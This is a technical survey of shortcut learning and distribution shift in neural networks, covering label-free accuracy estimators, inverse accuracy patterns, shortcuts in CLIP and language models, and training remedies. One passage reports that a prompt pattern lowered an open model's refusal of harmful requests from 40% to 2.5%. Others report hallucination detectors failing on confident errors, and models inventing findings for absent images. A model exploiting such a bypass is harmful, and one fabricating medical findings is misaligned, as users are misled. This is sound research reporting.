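Two models agree on an input if they give it the same label, so measuring agreement doesn't require the correct labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on held-out data and on data from a new source. Plotted against each other, the agreement rates on the two datasets lay on a line when the models' accuracies did, and not otherwise. The two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

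A developer can use this relationship to estimate accuracy at a new site from unlabelled inputs. They measure how often many pairs of networks agree on each of the two sources, fit a line to the results, and apply that line to each network's held-out accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, the estimate is 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the true accuracy line. A refined version also uses how often each network agrees with each of the others at the new site, and needs at least three networks.

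A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training. Baek and colleagues tried this with a single training run, and their predictions were off by 2.2 points on average for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points for ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of ImageNet. The method does not carry over to other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which the agreement line did not match the accuracy line.

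A developer can check the method without labels by seeing whether the agreements fall on a line. But the link between agreement and accuracy has been observed on benchmarks but not proved, and a shared shortcut could break it. Suppose several networks have learned the marker rule from the two-hospital example, and each also makes a different small share of random mistakes. At hospital C they would agree with one another exactly as often as on films from A and B. The agreements would form a perfect line, and the method would forecast an accuracy of about 80% at C, when the true accuracy is 50%.

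### Thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates a model's accuracy at a new site from the model's confidence. It needs only one model, labelled held-out data and unlabelled inputs from the new site. The developer first chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The estimated error rate at the new site is the share of inputs there below the same threshold.

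Suppose that a model is right on eight of ten held-out films, and that its confidence on the ten is

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58.

The error rate is 20%, so two films must fall below the threshold, and 0.70 will do. On ten unlabelled films from a new hospital, the confidence is

0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.79, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52.

Five of these are below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. Averaging the model's confidence on the new films would have given 73%, which is too high if the model is overconfident on them, as networks often are on unfamiliar data. The method matches only the number of held-out films below the threshold to the number the model got wrong, so the two films below it need not be the two errors.

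Garg and colleagues proved that the method can give the right answer even when a model relies partly on a spurious cue. In their example, the model also uses a core feature that always indicates the right label. The model makes mistakes only where the cue contradicts the core feature, and this conflict also makes its confidence lowest there. If such conflicts become more common at a new site, the share of inputs below the threshold rises by the same amount as the error rate. But if the core feature is also fainter there, as it might be in patients with milder disease, the estimate is too high.

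The proof does not cover a model that ignores the core feature. If the disease rates at hospitals A and B were swapped, the marker rule's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%. The markers and the rule's confidence scores would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 80%.

### Typical errors

Baek and colleagues compared the two estimators on the same collections of networks. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, using the refined version of the agreement method.

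| New data | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (a second re-creation) | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Later satellite photographs | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The errors are small in the first five rows, where agreement falls on a line, although the error for CIFAR-10.2 is about twice the 2% claimed for such cases in the paper's introduction. Both methods do worse in the last two rows, where agreement does not fall on a line. The built-in check would have warned a developer about both rows, but they are also the ones that most resemble the field studies of hospitals and camera traps.

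Thresholded confidence is especially inaccurate when a familiar class includes new kinds of example, such as a breed of dog absent from the training pictures. On four datasets built to test this, Garg and colleagues found average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points for one type of network, and earlier methods did worse.

### When a better test score goes with worse performance

All three methods assume that a higher held-out score is a good sign, or at least not a bad one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where it was a bad sign. They took ten networks with the same architecture but different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each many times on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the versions with higher held-out accuracy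 had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

The held-out scores in this experiment covered only a narrow range. To widen it, the researchers trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for relying on the same features. Among these more varied models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell, so a developer who picked the model with the highest held-out accuracy would have missed the one that worked best at the new hospital.

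An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues attributed the difference to which models researchers choose to compare. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical band, with the same held-out score but very different scores at the new hospital.

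The researchers also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, using only standard training and well-known adjustments to it. These patterns therefore appeared without the penalty designed to make models differ, which few developers would probably use. On Waterbirds, held-out accuracy and accuracy under the shift clearly peaked at different points in training. The researchers attribute these patterns to structural conflict, which they call misspecification.

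Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified wrong labels in the training data as another reason that higher held-out accuracy can accompany lower accuracy on other data. They trained networks on Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including the ones the researchers had corrupted. Networks with higher held-out accuracy were also more accurate on test data with a weaker colour cue when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on it when many were.

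They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region was spuriously linked to the label. The relationship was inverse in networks that had memorised wrong labels. It was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong ones. In these experiments, a spurious correlation was therefore not enough by itself to reverse the relationship, though the researchers also report evidence that it was necessary.

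Their explanation is that a model can memorise a wrong label only by putting weight on features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose that a linear model uses n such features, each with a weight of at least τ, and that the new site shifts them against those weights by an average of γ. The model's output then falls on average by at least

n · τ · γ.

If a model gives each of 200 irrelevant features a weight of 0.01, a shift of 0.5 in all of them can lower its output by 1, although each weight is too small to matter alone. That is enough to reverse any decision with a smaller margin. More data can make this worse by adding wrong labels for the model to memorise. If 1% of labels are wrong, a dataset of 10,000 contains 100 wrong labels and a dataset of a million contains 10,000. In simulations with wrong labels, larger datasets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy under the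 shift. This matters in practice in medicine, where labels often come from automatic readings of doctors' reports.

### Inverse patterns inside a rising average

Even when models fall on a rising line, the line describes only their average accuracy at the new site. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked among the new examples for those on which the better models did worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with many architectures and training settings, and recorded which new examples each model got right.

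Their search method, OODSelect, gives every new example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

correlation(held-out accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − total weight)²,

where S is the number of examples to select and λ sets the penalty for missing that number. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S.

In one study, 1,800 models were trained on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, then tested on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

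A model can be more accurate overall but less accurate on most of the X-rays. Suppose the selected X-rays make up 77% of the total, and model X is right on 70% of them and 95% of the rest, while model Y is right on 72% and 70%. Model Y is better on the selected X-rays, but model X is better overall, by about 76% to 72%. A negative correlation also need not mean a large loss, since model X is only two percentage points worse on the selected X-rays.

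For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The figures come from the paper's appendix, which gives −0.46 instead of −0.60 for the 55,000 X-rays. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

| New data | Selected examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
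|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
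| Sketches (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

PACS is the weakest case. Its models learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the search could find only 250 of 3,929 sketches with a correlation of −0.3. The rank correlation for those sketches is positive, as it is for hospital 5, so a few unusual models probably account for both results. The researchers write that using rank correlations leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the X-rays and the online comments but not for these two subsets.

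A search through 71,433 images for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this in several ways. They chose the examples using 60% of the models, picked settings with another 20% and computed the reported correlations on the last 20%, so the search could not simply exploit the quirks of particular models. The X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the test used models with different types of architecture. Randomly chosen subsets kept a positive correlation in nearly every case, and searches for subsets of different sizes tended to select the same examples.

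These checks make it very likely that the inverse patterns are real, but they don't show that spurious correlations cause them. Wrong labels at the new site could have a similar effect, because a model that reads X-rays better will disagree with a wrong label more often. The researchers tried to rule out difficulty as the cause by selecting the examples that most models got wrong, and usually found a correlation near zero. But if every model gets every selected example wrong, their scores are identical and there is nothing to correlate, so this comparison is not very informative. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a subset as large as 77% of the X-rays. However, such a subset can include many images that every model gets right, which add to its size without affecting the pattern much.

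The X-rays came with some medical records, which offer a clue to what the selected images have in common. Certain conditions of the lung lining were more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the whole collection (61%), while the share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same (39% and 38%). Most of the other datasets had no such records. AI models gave inconsistent answers when asked to describe what distinguished the selected pictures.

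The researchers also tested models that match pictures with text, without training them on any of these datasets. For these models, the correlation on the selected examples was positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of pictures were equally new to the models, or equally familiar if the pictures had been in the pretraining data.

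MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations show only that models with better average performance tended to do worse on those examples, not that the best model came last. The preprint's abstract says that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of example, while the abstract of the conference version from Salaudeen and colleagues says that it "can be".

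OODSelect also can't forecast performance before deployment, because it requires labels for the new examples to determine which ones each model got right. A hospital with those labels could test a model directly. The results are more useful as a warning to anyone who relies on the line, and the published subsets can be used to stress-test later models.

### Warnings during training

The methods described so far use a finished model or copies saved during training. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, asks whether the course of training can be used to predict that a model will fail on other data before the failure starts. The task was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. One coloured pixel in the corner of each training image revealed the label, and the test images representing other conditions lacked it. In many training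 runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while before a lasting gap opened.

Monin recorded nine quantities at every training step, including the loss, the model's confidence and the size of the weight updates. A simple statistical model used the last 100 steps to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five points would open within the next 200. It was right 74% of the time on test data in which half the cases were followed by such a gap. Predictions based on the training step alone were right 50% of the time, which is chance. In runs where no gap ever opened, the statistical model gave a false warning about 3% of the time.

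The predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on another type of network. A version that used only the network's confidence and uncertainty did better, at 65%, while one that used only the weights and their updates fell to 38%, worse than guessing. The experiment also left out runs in which the gap opened too early, and identifying those runs requires the test images without the pixel. The experiment shows that a warning sign can exist for a tiny network and a perfect one-pixel cue, but Monin makes no claim about larger models or other shifts.

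### What these forecasts can replace

Of the four things a developer might want to predict, these methods are most useful for average accuracy, though how useful depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If a model's true accuracy at a new site is 80%, a test on 200 labelled films from there will be off by about 2.3 points on average, and a test on 600 by about 1.3 points. Where agreement falls on a line, an estimate from unlabelled films can therefore be as accurate as a test on several hundred labelled ones. On the tissue slides, the same method was off by 5.5 points, which is worse than the average error of a test on 50 labelled films. A labelled test also needs no assumption about how the new site differs, as long as the films are a random sample of those the model will be used on there.

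The forecasts can also help rank models if the models differ by more than the error of the estimate. Accuracy-on-the-line is strongest across models with a wide range of scores, but developers usually choose among a few good models with similar scores. On the tissue slides, models with the same held-out score could differ by 45 points at a new hospital.

None of these methods can identify why a model fails, and they help little in finding the cases it will get wrong. Thresholded confidence divides inputs into two groups, but it is designed only to get the size of the groups right. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong about the same patients every time.

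## Shortcuts in large language and image-and-text models

Developers train large language models on trillions of words and word fragments, and image models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Such broad data probably include cows on beaches as well as cows on grass, so training on them might remove many shortcuts. But the breadth of the data also makes it harder to check whether those shortcuts are gone.

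### What changes at this scale

Nobody can look through data of this size. LAION-200M, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web, has 199,663,250 images, and viewing each for one second would take more than six years. The data are often not public either. OpenAI has not released the 400 million captioned pictures it used to train CLIP, its image-and-text model from 2021.

It is also hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that drawings, paintings and similar "renditions" make up at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training pictures and at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images. Sketches are therefore nearly new to a network trained on ImageNet, but the training data of a LAION-trained network includes millions of similar pictures. An earlier study by some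 of the same researchers found exact or near copies of images from many out-of-distribution test sets in this kind of training data.

### CLIP and the value of broad data

CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. To classify a new picture, it picks the best fit among captions such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples of the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural distribution shifts by up to 75%.

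Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the cause. They measured a model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line for ImageNet-trained models would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy elsewhere − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. If both kinds of model score 75% on ImageNet, CLIP therefore scores about 6 points higher on ImageNet-V2, and this difference is its effective robustness.

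Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP owed its robustness almost entirely to its more diverse training pictures. To test whether captions mattered, they recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained models on the same pictures with either captions or class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, well below CLIP. In another experiment, a CLIP model trained on 15 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr scored 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% on the shifted tests. A network that learned from the pictures alone, and then from simple labels extracted from some of the captions, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. The amount of data did not explain CLIP's robustness either, since changing it moves models along the line but not off it.

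Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested how much of that benefit came from having the test styles in the training data. They built a program to separate photographs from renditions, and trained CLIP models from scratch on about 57 million pictures each. The table gives the models' average accuracy on test sets after the researchers removed pictures of the wrong style.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
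|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions, such as sketches, fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger ones. Broad data clearly help, but mainly because they include conditions that would otherwise be unfamiliar. A good score on sketches is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform under conditions missing from its training data, and a developer who cannot inspect the data may not know which conditions are missing.

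### Backgrounds still matter

CLIP models also rely on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually build robustness tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. The paper introduces CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP models with different designs and training data all did markedly worse on animals in uncommon surroundings, while the same backgrounds had little influence on ImageNet models. This does not show that ImageNet models are more robust in general, because CounterAnimal targets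 CLIP's weaknesses. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that larger models and better pretraining data reduced the problem.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that pretraining on larger datasets tended to make image classifiers less vulnerable to spurious features, but that some models lost part of this improvement after fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet. A robustness score for a pretrained model may therefore overstate the robustness of the fine-tuned version a company deploys.

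### Sentence patterns as a cue

A language model can use the grammar of a question as a cue to its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with") so that it would not reveal the topic.

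The researchers then changed the words or used the pattern of another type of fact, and counted how often the model still gave the expected name. These are the results for the largest version, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Change to the words | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
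| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but using a sentence pattern from another subject cut it by more than half. The pattern alone was not enough, since random words arranged in it rarely produced the expected name. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", was not typical of these fine-tuned models.

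The evidence about commercial models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues had models judge whether a text is positive or negative, using prompts reworded with synonyms. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% for patterns they classed as familiar and 36% for the others, and GPT-4o mini's was 100% and 44%. But they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Any model sensitive to phrasing would probably show a gap on this test, because a prompt that worked is likely to work again with a few synonyms. GPT-4o mini's scores on familiar patterns for this task are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests very few prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, since they could not confirm what data the models had been trained on, and they tested no reasoning models.

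They also found that patterns can affect safety training. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a set of step-by-step reasoning examples before each request. They think the model had learned to associate the pattern with answering because those examples contained no refusals. That explanation may be incomplete, since instructions from mathematics examples, which presumably also contained few refusals, raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variations.

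### Spurious cues in post-training

After pretraining, developers adjust a language model's behaviour with further examples, a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad.

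Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data, then tested the models on a wider range of cases. The table shows average accuracy at each level for five of the nine patterns.

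| Pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contains a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Document questions: contains a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Document questions: found late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
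| Document questions: is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

An irrelevant word or date hardly affected accuracy, but it fell much more when the answers in the training data were too much alike or always came from the same part of the text. Accuracy does not show whether a model learned the cue, however, because a model that had started adding dates to its answers could still get them right.

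The table also doesn't prove that DPO resists spurious cues. SFT used a learning rate almost seven times that of DPO, so it probably changed the models more. DPO's accuracy on document questions stayed between 28% and 31% in every condition, which is consistent with DPO having changed the models little. The researchers trained one model for each combination of size, dataset, method and level, 162 in total, so they could not measure how much the results vary between random seeds.

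The length of an answer is another potential cue. Many developers train a reward model, which scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model then fits their choices best if it gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model trained to maximise this reward will favour the longer answer every time, not 60% of the time. A held-out test of the reward model would not expose the problem, because the held-out choices contain the same preference for length.

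DPO has no separate reward model, but it can learn the same preference for longer answers from its training pairs. Shuieh and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which preference training taught models little except to write longer answers. Those studies show that the problem can occur, but not how strongly current models prefer length.

### Confident errors that detectors miss

Language models sometimes state false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as inconsistent answers to a repeated question. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these detectors still work when a spurious correlation makes the model confident.

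The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. If there are n possible values, the surname therefore predicts the right one with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With 100 cities and a ρ of 0.9, this is about 90%. When ρ is zero, a model asked about a person it has not seen in training has no clue to the city, and its uncertainty shows that it doesn't know the answer. When ρ is 0.9, the model can guess the city from the surname and be about as confident in that guess as in a fact it has learned.

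Detectors that worked well when ρ was zero became much less accurate as ρ rose, both for small models trained from scratch and for SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. As ρ rose, small models trained to say "I don't know" about strangers also refused fewer questions about strangers and recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about. Increasing the small models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

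For existing models, the researchers could not set ρ, so they estimated how strongly the subjects of a question and its answer are associated. They divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. If one appears in 200 articles, the other in 100 and both in 50, the overlap is 50/250, or 0.2. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B gave more confident and more consistent answers when the overlap was higher, even when the answers were wrong. On the questions with the highest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance for the two models the researchers could examine internally, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B.

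This part of the study is less conclusive. Subjects that often appear together are often related, so overlap is also legitimate evidence for an answer, and questions with high overlap may differ from the rest in other ways. Whatever the cause, the model's confidence is least informative about some of the most plausible-looking errors, which is a practical problem for anyone monitoring a deployed model.

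### Answers about images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial-input test of models that accept both images and text. The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and asked them without providing an image or mentioning that it was missing. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, instead of pointing out that there was no image. The researchers call such a description a mirage. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, the mirage rate for most models was 90% to 100%.

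Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* reports that the preprint covered 12 models in all and had not been peer-reviewed. The named models all date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. It named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image failed to upload, a doctor might receive a made-up diagnosis of a serious disease.

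Models also did well on standard benchmarks without the images. The table gives their accuracy with and without images on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The accuracy without images was calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% / 43.8% | 63.5% / 44.9% | 68.8% / 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% / 43.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 77.8% / 37.9% |
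| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% / 47.9% | 68.0% / 49.6% | 81.0% / 44.6% |

Across four models and six benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. They also say that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and microscopy benchmarks. The 70% to 80% figure includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would give 50% accuracy. A model that scored 70% with the images could therefore keep 71% of its accuracy without using any cue.

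All three models scored much higher on MicroVQA than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so guessing does not fully explain their results. GPT-5.1 also did worse on most kinds of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark designers often use such instructions to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss many of these questions.

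The researchers measured the cues in one dataset by training a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on its questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every image-and-text model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the questions contain strong cues, but it doesn't show that the larger models use them when they have the X-ray.

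Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without its image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks in the table and changed the ranking of the models on two of them, although Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. Scores on the remaining questions are an imperfect measure of visual ability. Random guessing by three models would be enough to remove 49% of the MicroVQA questions. The procedure also tends to leave questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below chance. The researchers recommend using the results only to compare the models whose answers determined which questions were removed.

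### Shortcut or missing ability

A large model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or skill for the task, or because it relies on a shortcut. Changing only the cue, as in the planted-cue experiments, can help distinguish the two. Accuracy should stay about the same if the model lacks the ability. If it relies on the cue, accuracy should rise when the cue points to the right answer and fall when it points to a wrong one, and the model's wrong answers should be the ones the cue suggests.

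The surname experiment comes closest to this design. The researchers changed only the strength of the correlation, and models of the same size then recalled fewer facts about people they had learned about, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The Waterbirds result is also fairly clear, because the same birds appeared on both backgrounds. CounterAnimal uses different photographs for the two settings, so some animals in uncommon places may just be harder to see. The results for CLIP models trained only on photographs are even harder to interpret. Those models may have relied on textures that drawings lack, or they may never have learned what a drawn dog looks like.

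A model may rely on a cue because it lacks the fact needed to answer, so both explanations can be true of the same error. An experimenter can test for this by adding the fact to the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it was using the cue only because it lacked the fact. If it still gives the answer the cue suggests, it is following the cue despite having the information it needs.

Removing the image does not provide this test, because the model then has nothing to override. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats matching answers only as an indirect sign that the model ignored the image. The answers could also match because the image and the text supported the same answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) adds a more demanding condition, in which the model sees a real image of the right kind but not the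 one the question is about. Its training method eliminated mirages for blank images. Most of the remaining errors were on these wrong images, and the trained models also declined to answer some questions that came with the right image.

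## Training remedies, stress tests and what approval rules ask for

Some training methods make models far less reliant on a shortcut, but developers still need to anticipate it, because the most successful methods require people to name the cue in advance and label at least some examples by it.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can fail on a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead. Sagawa and colleagues tested it in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Developers first sort the training examples by label and suspected cue, which in Waterbirds gives groups of 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 pictures. They then look for the model that minimises

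max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η · loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Suppose η is 0.5 and two groups start with equal weights. If the procedure draws an example with a loss of 0.2 from the first group and then one with a loss of 1.2 from the second, the weights become 0.38 and 0.62.

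In the two-hospital example with disease rates of 90% and 10%, ordinary training favours the marker rule, which scores 90% on average but 0% on healthy patients at hospital A. Group DRO favours the lung rule, which scores 80% in every group. Changing the objective therefore resolves the structural conflict but lowers accuracy on the held-out test by ten percentage points.

Group DRO has little effect if a network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training. Because small groups are easier to overfit, they also added C/√n to each group's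 loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest Waterbirds group as for the largest.

With the best settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sampling every group equally often did nearly as well on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the researchers also used group labels to choose the settings.

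### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining needs far fewer group labels. It relies on the finding that networks often encode core features they barely use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* showed this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test pictures with plain grey, which raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network whose training pictures included no exceptions, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

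The developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of group-labelled examples. The developer keeps every example in the smallest group and draws the same number from each of the others. The new layer is fitted by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. The researchers fitted the layer ten times, with different draws, and averaged the results. On ImageNet-sized data, the retraining takes minutes.

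Retraining the last layer fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, the researchers could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues. Retraining the last layer on pictures with randomised cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

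### Inferring the groups

Other methods try to find the groups automatically. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its errors should include many of the exceptions to it. The table gives worst-group accuracy as reported in the last-layer paper.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Online comments |
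|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
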